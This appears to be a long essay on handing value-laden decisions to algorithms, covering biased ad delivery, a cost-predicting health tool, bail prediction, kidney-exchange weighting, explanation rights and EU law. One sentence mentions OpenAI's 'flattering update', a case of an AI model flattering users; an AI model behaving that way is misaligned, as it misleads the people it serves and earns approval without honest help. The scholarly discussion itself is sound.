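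The correction also reduced the number of people advertisements reached by 9.8% and raised the amount advertisers paid for each person reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups, so the system made the audience more equal partly by showing the advertisement less. Imana and colleagues then divided the same budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so at least part of the extra cost is avoidable.

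Advertisers mostly can't divide their budgets between men and women themselves. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform refused, because federal law doesn't allow an employer to aim a job advertisement at one sex. This rule against discrimination blocked a simple way to reach both sexes equally. Meta could divide the budget for advertisers, since it already estimates the make-up of each audience.

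The settlement also lets Meta comply without helping many people. It counts views instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also counts large and small advertisements equally. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political advertisements that Meta could meet the race target while leaving 79% of all views uncorrected if it exempted the largest campaigns. They don't claim that Meta has done so, but the official reviewer, whom Meta pays, would have little chance of catching it, because the reviewer mostly checks calculations on data that Meta supplies. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that outside researchers can also miss a small skew in a small sample when they have to guess people's race, because wrong guesses can hide it.

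*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes Meta's system as an exception, because the usual limits on targeting don't counter skew that arises during delivery. The American settlement doesn't cover other countries. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, decided that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex, and France's rights ombudsman reached a similar conclusion later that year.

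### A health programme that predicted costs

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so software helps pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

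The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, as a proxy for how much care they needed. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Even a tool that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated how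 ill Black patients were, without anyone gaming the measure.

To see how many Black patients the tool had passed over, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Hospitals could not adopt this correction directly, because it uses illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real tool would have to predict.

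The researchers therefore trained three new tools on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table shows which patients each tool put in the top 3%, and that group's share of all patients' costs and active chronic conditions.

| What the tool predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
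| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients. Choosing between the rows is a value-laden decision, although it looks like a technical detail. A hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients has a reason to choose the first row, while one that wants to help the sickest has a reason to choose the last.

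Doctors made the final enrolment decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the tool, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a prediction target that combined health with costs, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop this approach into a better tool.

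### Who could have chosen differently

Facebook chose rewarding predicted interest as its objective, and the health company chose predicting costs. The health company was following the rest of its industry, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had made the same choice, so the pursuit of profit can't fully explain it. In contrast, nobody set the price of women's attention, which resulted from the bids of many retailers. Facebook could still have changed how its software responded to that price without changing the price.

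It is less clear who knew. The health company probably didn't, because the industry tested such tools by how well they predicted costs, and this one passed. But the company held records that would have revealed the problem if it had compared scores with illnesses. Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown of their audience by sex, so both it and the careers website could see that more men were getting the advertisement. It gave no breakdown by race, which researchers had to work out from voter records. The studies of 2019 then pointed out the problem at both the health company and Facebook.

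The careers website could do little except bid more. Facebook could change its delivery system, but its main correction came only after the government had sued, and advertisers paid for much of it, although Meta is profitable enough to have absorbed that cost. The health company could correct most of the bias by changing what its tool predicted, without collecting new kinds of data or inventing a new method. That change might disadvantage its customers, because in the researchers' tests the group chosen for illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen for cost. A hospital short of money might prefer a rival's tool that still selects the most expensive patients.

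## The case for handing value-laden decisions to opaque systems

Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could overrule the software's choice of patients, but they corrected little of its bias. Because of results like this, people who favour delegation question how much human judgement adds. They argue that software can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, and that we can check whether it does without understanding how it works.

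### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. In New York, the law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court, so the decision depended heavily on a prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to test whether a model could predict this risk better than the judges. The model used each defendant's age, charges and criminal record, but not race. It combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so its scores are hard to trace to any simple reason.

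The records show whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether the jailed ones would have. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since cases reach judges more or less by chance. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. Suppose the model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If seven of those ten had missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, three fewer than under the strict judge. The outcomes for all 90 are known because the lenient judge released them.

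Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that jailing people in order of predicted risk could cut crime, including missed court appearances, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either policy could also reduce racial disparities. These estimates involve some guesswork because they assume that jailed defendants are similar to released ones with the same records. If judges jailed some people because of something they saw only in the courtroom, the true gains would be smaller.

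*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that found no such gains. A judge received a risk score and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases, but not in the others. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and in about 25% when the judge did, but the rate of mistaken decisions stayed the same. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more mistakes, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results.

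Defenders can rightly reply that the Dane County score is a much cruder tool, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and record. But anyone can check such a score by hand, so a court has a reason to accept an opaque model only if it predicts noticeably better. The evidence on that is mixed, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. They suggest that complex models improve predictions most when the data are images, sound or text, whereas courts record only a few facts about each defendant. They found just one advanced machine-learning system in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

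The judges may also be part of the problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a court could gain by letting only those judges override it, if the court could identify them in advance. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, report that detention before trial fell by 8.5% when a large Texas county introduced risk scores overnight, but that the effect disappeared within two months.

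Even with a perfect forecast, the city would have to choose between less crime, fewer people in jail, and some mixture of the two. The bail study is good evidence for delegating the prediction, but the city can't use it to decide how many missed court dates would justify keeping one more person in jail.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on results without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Wrong explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would keep the cancer from coming back, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong. When theories are this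 unreliable, London thinks, doctors should care most about whether something works, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "simply a lethal prejudice".

Critics often respond by citing a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. It did so because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients. The researchers preferred a simpler model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

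London replies that the prediction was right about what happens to patients under ordinary care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. He therefore wants regulators to approve a system only for the task it was tested on, ideally in a trial against ordinary care, and he wants hospitals to keep checking it afterwards.

This is a sensible answer, but it requires a lot from the testers. The tool that chose patients by their expected costs had passed its industry's usual tests. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of this debate, accepts the case against black boxes that act on their own, but not the case against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. A doctor who gets an unexplained warning can still examine the patient.

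London's examples also differ from many value-laden decisions because people largely agree on what counts as a good result. Nearly everyone wants the patient with pneumonia to live, so researchers can run a trial and count survivors. But no trial can show whether the last bed in intensive care should go to the youngest patient or to the one most likely to recover. People have to decide which result they want before they can test whether a system achieves it.

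### People are opaque too

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. A judge who says a defendant seemed unreliable could be just as wrong about her own reasons.

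Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to accuse critics of a double standard. They agree that explanations are desirable but worry that people expect more from software than any human can provide. We justify our decisions by saying what we believed and wanted, and nobody expects a loan officer to explain what happened in her brain. In their view, it should usually be enough for a lender's software to report that the applicant's debts were too large for her income. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose explanation Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, say the double standard arises because people wrongly think they understand how other people make decisions.

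Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two steps. The first is that opaque software is at least as transparent as a person, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry about its opacity. He rejects the second step because people may be worried that software is opaque in a different way from people. We have spent years learning how other people go wrong, so we know that a tired judge may be careless and a manager may favour his friends, but few of us would have guessed that stickers on a stop sign could make a program misread it.

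Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), defend the double standard. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply their arguments to automated transport among other cases. Their view is plausible when a driverless car crashes. Engineers need to find the fault in its software, because thousands of other cars may be running the same software and need the same repair. Learning that the car "thought" the road was empty isn't enough for that. Nobody can repair a human driver in this way, so there is less point in asking for the same detail.

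A defender of opaque systems can accept this and still ask what should happen in the meantime. If the cars already kill half as many people as human drivers do, keeping them off the road until engineers can explain every fault would lead to more deaths. The answer depends on how much safer the cars are, which is the argument from results again. By itself, the charge of a double standard shows only that people and software are both hard to understand, which is no reason to prefer the software. It also doesn't address the separate objection that people may have a right to an explanation from anyone who exercises power over them, however accurate the decisions are.

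### Testing a system on altered cases

In one respect, software may be easier to examine than a person, because an investigator can run it again with one fact changed. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented CVs to American employers, and found that applicants with typically white names got about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. This showed that employers as a group discriminated, but not that any particular employer had. An employer who ignored one applicant may have had a better one that week, and an investigator can't make him forget the applications and judge them again with the names switched.

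Mullainathan later worked with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein on *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which argues that software makes this kind of test possible. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the one that trains it. Investigators can run altered applications through the scoring program, and they can train a new version with different data or a different target and see who gains. Neither test requires anyone to understand the calculations that produce the scores. The four don't conclude that software is objective. "Algorithms do not build themselves", they write, and they want investigators to examine the people who chose the target, the inputs and the training data.

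Changing one fact can miss much of a model's bias. Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant at 62, and the score stays the same when the investigator changes "woman" to "man". The model may still take off 15 points for a long gap in employment, and women may have more such gaps. The health care tool would also have passed this kind of test, because it didn't use race.

Investigators also need access. Obermeyer and colleagues had the hospital's records, but Imana and colleagues could test Facebook's system only by buying advertisements. If the owner refuses access, a testable system becomes as hard to examine as any employer, and perhaps harder, because a court can question an employer under oath. The argument therefore supports using complex systems only if investigators can test them.

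### Sparing people a tragic choice

The philosopher John Danaher defends delegation for a reason that doesn't depend on the machine being more accurate. Suppose two patients need the only available ventilator and have about the same chance of surviving. The doctor will fail one of them whatever she does, and she may feel guilty for years even if she has done nothing wrong.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes several ways people cope with tragic choices. They may persuade themselves that nothing was really lost, make the choice and live with the distress, or hand it to someone else, who then bears the burden. Danaher thinks a machine offers a "reduced cost form of delegation" because it feels no guilt, but people get this benefit only if they don't then look for someone to blame. He concludes that a responsibility gap, in which a harm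 seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it, is sometimes welcome.

There is some evidence that making value-laden decisions hurts. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) interviewed French and American parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors had usually made the decision, and in the United States the parents had. The American parents expressed more guilt and other painful feelings. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the French parents had left the decision to people they could talk to, not to a machine.

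An obvious objection is that somebody still has to tell the machine whom to favour. Danaher's defender can answer that it is easier to write a rule for patients one will never meet than to choose between two people in the next room. That seems right, but a printed rule would give the doctor the same relief without being opaque, and so would a coin toss if the patients' chances really are equal. The distress may also do some good, because a doctor who has had to make this choice might press the hospital to buy more ventilators.

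Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that he is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability. A hospital could therefore compensate a family without anyone deciding that a doctor was to blame. His argument is strongest where every option is about equally bad and people have already tried to avoid the choice. It would be a weak justification for companies that run social media feeds or lend money, because they rarely face such choices.

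### Letting the people affected set the values

The people who will live with a machine's decisions could be the ones who set its values. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect food that shops would otherwise throw away and take it to organisations that can use it. The nearest organisation is the most convenient for the volunteer, but a poorer neighbourhood further away may need the food more. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff build the rule for choosing where the food goes.

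Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a donation. Software then looked for weights that would reproduce the answers. To see how, suppose a model gives each recipient *b* points for every percentage point of poverty in its area and takes away *a* points for every minute of driving. A volunteer compares two recipients:

| | Drive | Poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Food pantry | 10 minutes | 10% |
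| Shelter | 25 minutes | 30% |

She picks the shelter, so 20 more points of poverty must outweigh 15 more minutes of driving for her. That means 20*b* is greater than 15*a*, so *b* is more than 0.75*a*. If she refuses to drive 30 minutes further for the same difference in poverty, *b* must be less than 1.5*a*. Further answers narrow the range. Since people aren't perfectly consistent, the real method uses the weights that make the whole set of answers most likely.

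When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the rankings count as votes. Lee and colleagues combined them with the Borda count, which gives a recipient one point for every other recipient ranked below it. Participants also decided how much weight each group's votes should have, and gave the most to the charity's staff.

A voting rule brings in value judgements of its own. Suppose there are five models and three recipients:

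| | Shelter | School | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from each of three models | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from each of two models | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The school wins, although three of the five models rank the shelter first. If the church closes and drops off the list, the shelter beats the school by three points to two, even though no model's ranking of the two has changed. The Borda count is defensible here, since the school is acceptable to everyone and two models rank the shelter last. But a participant who knows only her own weights would have trouble predicting such results.

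The participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also report that the process seemed fairer to participants, led to a better distribution of food and revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions. These results are encouraging, but a participant can be confident in a model that misrepresents her beliefs, and the people involved were willing to spend hours on the subject. The results are also weak evidence for opaque systems, because each person's weights fit on an index card and anyone can recalculate the votes.

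### Weights for kidney patients

Many people would give a kidney to a relative but have the wrong blood or tissue type. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor matches the other pair's patient, and longer chains of swaps are possible. Software searches for the combination that allows the most transplants. Often several combinations allow the same number, and the program has to pick one.

Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public how to break these ties. They described eight imaginary patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and did or didn't have a history of cancer. In each question people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The researchers then gave each kind of patient a weight, so that the chance of people choosing a patient with weight *p* over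 one with weight *q* was

*p* / (*p* + *q*)

The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer got a weight of 1, and an otherwise identical 70-year-old got 0.070. The formula implies that people would choose the younger of these two patients about 93% of the time (1 / 1.070). The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer got only 0.003. The program still maximises the number of transplants first, so the weights don't reduce the total, but they make a low-weighted patient less likely to get one.

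The program adds these weights together as if they measured how much each transplant is worth, but they only reflect how often people in the survey preferred each patient when comparing two at a time. Suppose the program can arrange three transplants in two ways. One helps a patient with a weight of 1 and two with weights of 0.003, for a total of 1.006. The other helps three patients with the second-highest weight, 0.236, for a total of 0.708. The program picks the first, but the people surveyed might well have preferred the second.

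A single set of weights also hides disagreement. If 60% of people would favour one patient and 40% the other, the program chooses the first every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up by Freedman, proposes learning the range of people's views and drawing a new set of weights from it each time the program runs, so that minority views sometimes determine the choice. Patients who would lose every tie under fixed weights could then win some, though patients might object that their treatment depends partly on chance.

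The survey's questions are not neutral either. The researchers had to choose which facts to show, and whether drinking should count at all is a moral question. Someone who thinks hospitals should never rank patients by age could express this only by answering at random when asked to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old.

### How well models capture moral judgements

Researchers have since looked more closely at whether weights describe how people think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about who should get a kidney. Participants didn't all reason in the same way. Some used rules of thumb to simplify the decision, some changed their minds, and some weren't sure of their answers.

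Some rules of thumb cannot be expressed as fixed weights. Suppose someone always picks the younger patient, unless the two are less than five years apart, in which case she picks the one with more children to look after. She picks a patient who is four years older and has one child over a patient with none, so one child must count for more than four years of age. But she turns down a patient who is six years older and has five children in favour of a patient with none, so five children must count for less than six years. No fixed weight per child and per year can fit both choices. A model with fixed weights would have to be a compromise, and it could still predict most of her choices while misrepresenting her reasons.

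People's answers also vary from one day to the next. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people the same kidney questions repeatedly and found that they changed their answers to the controversial ones about 10% to 18% of the time. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) treats stability over time as a necessary test for a model of kidney preferences, alongside accuracy for individuals and groups. A defender of delegation may count this inconsistency in favour of software, which would at least treat identical patients alike. But if someone changes her answer because she has thought harder, a model fitted to all her answers averages her better judgement with her worse one.

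A hospital could ask a language model instead of running the survey. In a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". This shows that people liked the advice, but approval can be misleading, as it was with OpenAI's flattering update.

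Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared the moral choices of language models with those of people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They report that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice even when the dilemma stayed the same. Companies have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may do better. A hospital could check its own model by asking it each question in both wordings.

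## The case against handing them over

A hospital that tests a language model with reworded questions can learn whether the model's answers are consistent, but not whether a model should be answering such questions. Many critics of delegation accept that software may make fewer mistakes than doctors or judges. They worry about what people lose when they can't understand or challenge a decision, and some of their objections would apply even to a system that was nearly always right.

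### The value judgement inside a threshold

As with bail, even an accurate prediction doesn't settle what to do. In Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, Cathy O'Neil describes a California group that wanted software to screen calls about possible child abuse because it couldn't send a caseworker after every call. The software could prompt investigations of families where there is no abuse (false positives) or leave abused children unvisited (false negatives). O'Neil asks how many false positives people would accept to avoid one false negative, and says nobody can train the software without an answer.

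The answer determines how likely abuse has to be before the agency acts. Let *p* be the probability that a call concerns real abuse. If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If it doesn't, it makes a mistake with probability *p*. Investigating has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive < *p* × cost of a false negative

Adding *p* × cost of a false positive to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs shows that the agency should investigate whenever *p* is above the threshold

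*t* = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a missed case is three times as bad as a needless investigation, *t* is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If it is nine times as bad, *t* is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose the agency gets 1,000 calls. The software gives 50 of them a 40% probability of abuse, 150 a 12% probability, and 800 a 2% probability. If these probabilities are right, about 54 of the calls concern real abuse.

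| A missed case is | Threshold | Families investigated | Needless investigations | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as bad | 25% | 50 | 30 | 34 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 200 | 162 | 16 |

With the lower threshold, the agency finds 18 more abused children and sends caseworkers to 132 more families where nothing is wrong. The software makes the same predictions in both rows, and more data wouldn't show which threshold is right. At a threshold of 50%, a common default, the agency in this example would investigate nobody. A programmer who leaves it there treats the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

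The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to others.

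A defender of delegation can say the same, and propose that software estimate *p* while elected officials set *t*. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements also affect the evidence. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, and counting them as healthy makes harm to people more likely. Similarly, somebody has to decide which past cases count as abuse before the screening software can learn from them. O'Neil adds that agencies tend to hold more information about families who are poor or have been on welfare, so the choice of records affects which families get a visit.

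Caseworkers also have thresholds, but they may be unable to state them, and two caseworkers in the same office may have different ones. Software at least requires a number that other people can argue about. The objection is therefore strongest against agencies that keep the number secret or don't realise they have chosen one. O'Neil wants data scientists to translate society's ethical decisions into code instead of making those decisions themselves. She expects this to reduce profits and put the first company to do it at a disadvantage, so she favours laws that bind its competitors as well.

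### Government by systems that citizens can't follow

Danaher welcomes machines for some tragic choices but worries more about their use in government. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) argues that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Increasing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it makes both harder. Danaher models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Even if some people know best, others can reasonably object to living under decisions whose reasons they can't assess.

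Danaher illustrates how this could happen with an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each product to any shelf with room, so workers need its directions to find anything. The workers know why the company does this, and it does reduce waste, but they couldn't run the warehouse without the software. He fears that governments could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another. If a tax office used software to find likely tax evaders, he thinks citizens would need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just know its purpose.

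Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies. Refusing to use such systems would mean giving up benefits such as catching more tax evaders and perhaps reducing officials' prejudice. Having people review the decisions doesn't help if no reviewer can follow them, and if only specialists can, rule by experts replaces rule by algorithms. Citizens could have their own software to interpret the government's, but Danaher points out that in chess teams of a person and a computer, strong players sometimes did worse because they were too ready to overrule the computer. So a citizen might end up obeying her own software without understanding the government's.

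This standard would also count against much of the government we have. Few people could examine how a central bank sets interest rates, but many accept its decisions because an elected legislature gave it the job and can take it away. Danaher grants that citizens already defer to experts, but sees this as a compromise we should escape if we can. If the compromise is tolerable, review by accountable specialists is a better remedy than he allows.

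Lazar (2022) sets a less demanding standard in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that people with power over others must use it for good ends, in the right way, and with the right to do so, and that the public must be able to check the last two. He imagines a town that uses a secret system to appoint 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record of their names. One of them tells you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Neither of you can show that he is a warden, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority.

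Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not only to the person affected. Someone refused a visa for good reasons may have no complaint of her own, but the country's citizens have one if nobody authorised the rule. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out, without understanding every calculation, what the rule was, what evidence the system used, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible.

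One of his cases is Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, in which the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The software calculates that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and sends her a demand for money she doesn't owe. In 2020 the government agreed to repay more than A$700 million. The scheme failed even though its rule was simple arithmetic that could easily be explained.

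Lazar also answers the argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. He says that people have reason to overthrow even a wise dictator, and that they accept unexplained medicines only because trials can show that the medicines work, they have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. Randomised trials of bail decisions are possible, though Lazar says they are not. The trial in Dane County varied whether the judge saw the risk score. But he is right that defendants and courts often want different things, so a defendant has less reason than a patient to accept a decision on trust.

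Lazar's reply to the objection that people are opaque too is that an institution can explain its procedures without knowing anyone's private motives. This reply also helps defenders of complex models, because Lazar thinks institutions could already give most of these explanations for algorithms. A well-documented neural network might satisfy him on most points. He adds that a community which relies on models no one understands governs itself less fully, like a person who lives by her horoscope and happens to do well. But this loss is a matter of degree, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

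### An explanation that people can use

An explanation can satisfy the public and still be useless to the person who was turned down for the job. *The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know from a "red" score that anything might be wrong.

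Vredenburgh argues that people need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around those rules, and contest mistakes. She calls this "informed self-advocacy". It matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices. To influence a rule or contest a decision, people have to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they have to know what they generally need to do to get the result they want.

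A correlation won't help a rejected loan applicant plan what to change. Suppose a lender's software finds that people who apply before noon repay more often. If she applies earlier next time, she may get a better score, but she will be no more able to repay. If the lender instead tells her that people who reduce their debts usually find it easier to repay, she has a reason to reduce hers.

One objection is that a simple explanation of a complex model will be partly false, and an accurate one will be too complicated to use. Vredenburgh replies that a general description of the rules is often enough. Australians could contest their debts once campaigners had publicised the averaging rule, even if they didn't know exactly how the software had handled their case. She also wants people to have free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to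 cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

She would forbid opaque procedures for important decisions that impose a harm or remove an entitlement when people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. She would accept vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs, where it matters more that competing applicants are equally well informed. She is less convincing about costs. Software may generate explanations cheaply, but providing free advocates is expensive, and she recognises that an explanation achieves little without a working appeal process.

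The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different problem. Experts who must justify their decisions to the public may start to make the ones they can easily explain instead of the best ones. A social worker might have a well-founded worry about a family that she can't put into terms an outsider would accept. If she must justify every visit to the public, she may stop acting on such worries. This is a good reason to let experts explain some decisions to specialist reviewers instead. It is a weaker defence of software, because a program's owner can't assume that an unexplained pattern reflects expertise.

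### What European law requires

European law already gives people some right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested the customer couldn't afford it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the customer was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

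The court said that a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

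This is more useful to a customer than source code, but less than Vredenburgh wants. Someone who learns that she would have passed with a different address still doesn't know why her address should count. The right is also limited to automated decisions. The court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so some lenders can't avoid the law by having an employee approve every result.

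Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must involve a use that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, or the pricing of life and health insurance. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems. An amending law has postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

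Social media feeds aren't on the high-risk list. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what users see. The company with the three posts would have to disclose that it ranks by predicted clicks, but not how its readers rated the results.

### Whether the model has to be opaque

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions rarely require an opaque model. One of her examples is a short set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that can draw on more than 130 pieces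 of information.

Rudin also criticises using a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the simpler model always matched the original, no one would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets an explanation that doesn't fit what the original did. She suspects that simple alternatives usually exist, because when many models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be easy to understand.

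Jongbin Jung and colleagues found something similar for bail. A checklist that used only a defendant's age and record of missed court dates performed about as well as a complex model, and both did better than judges.

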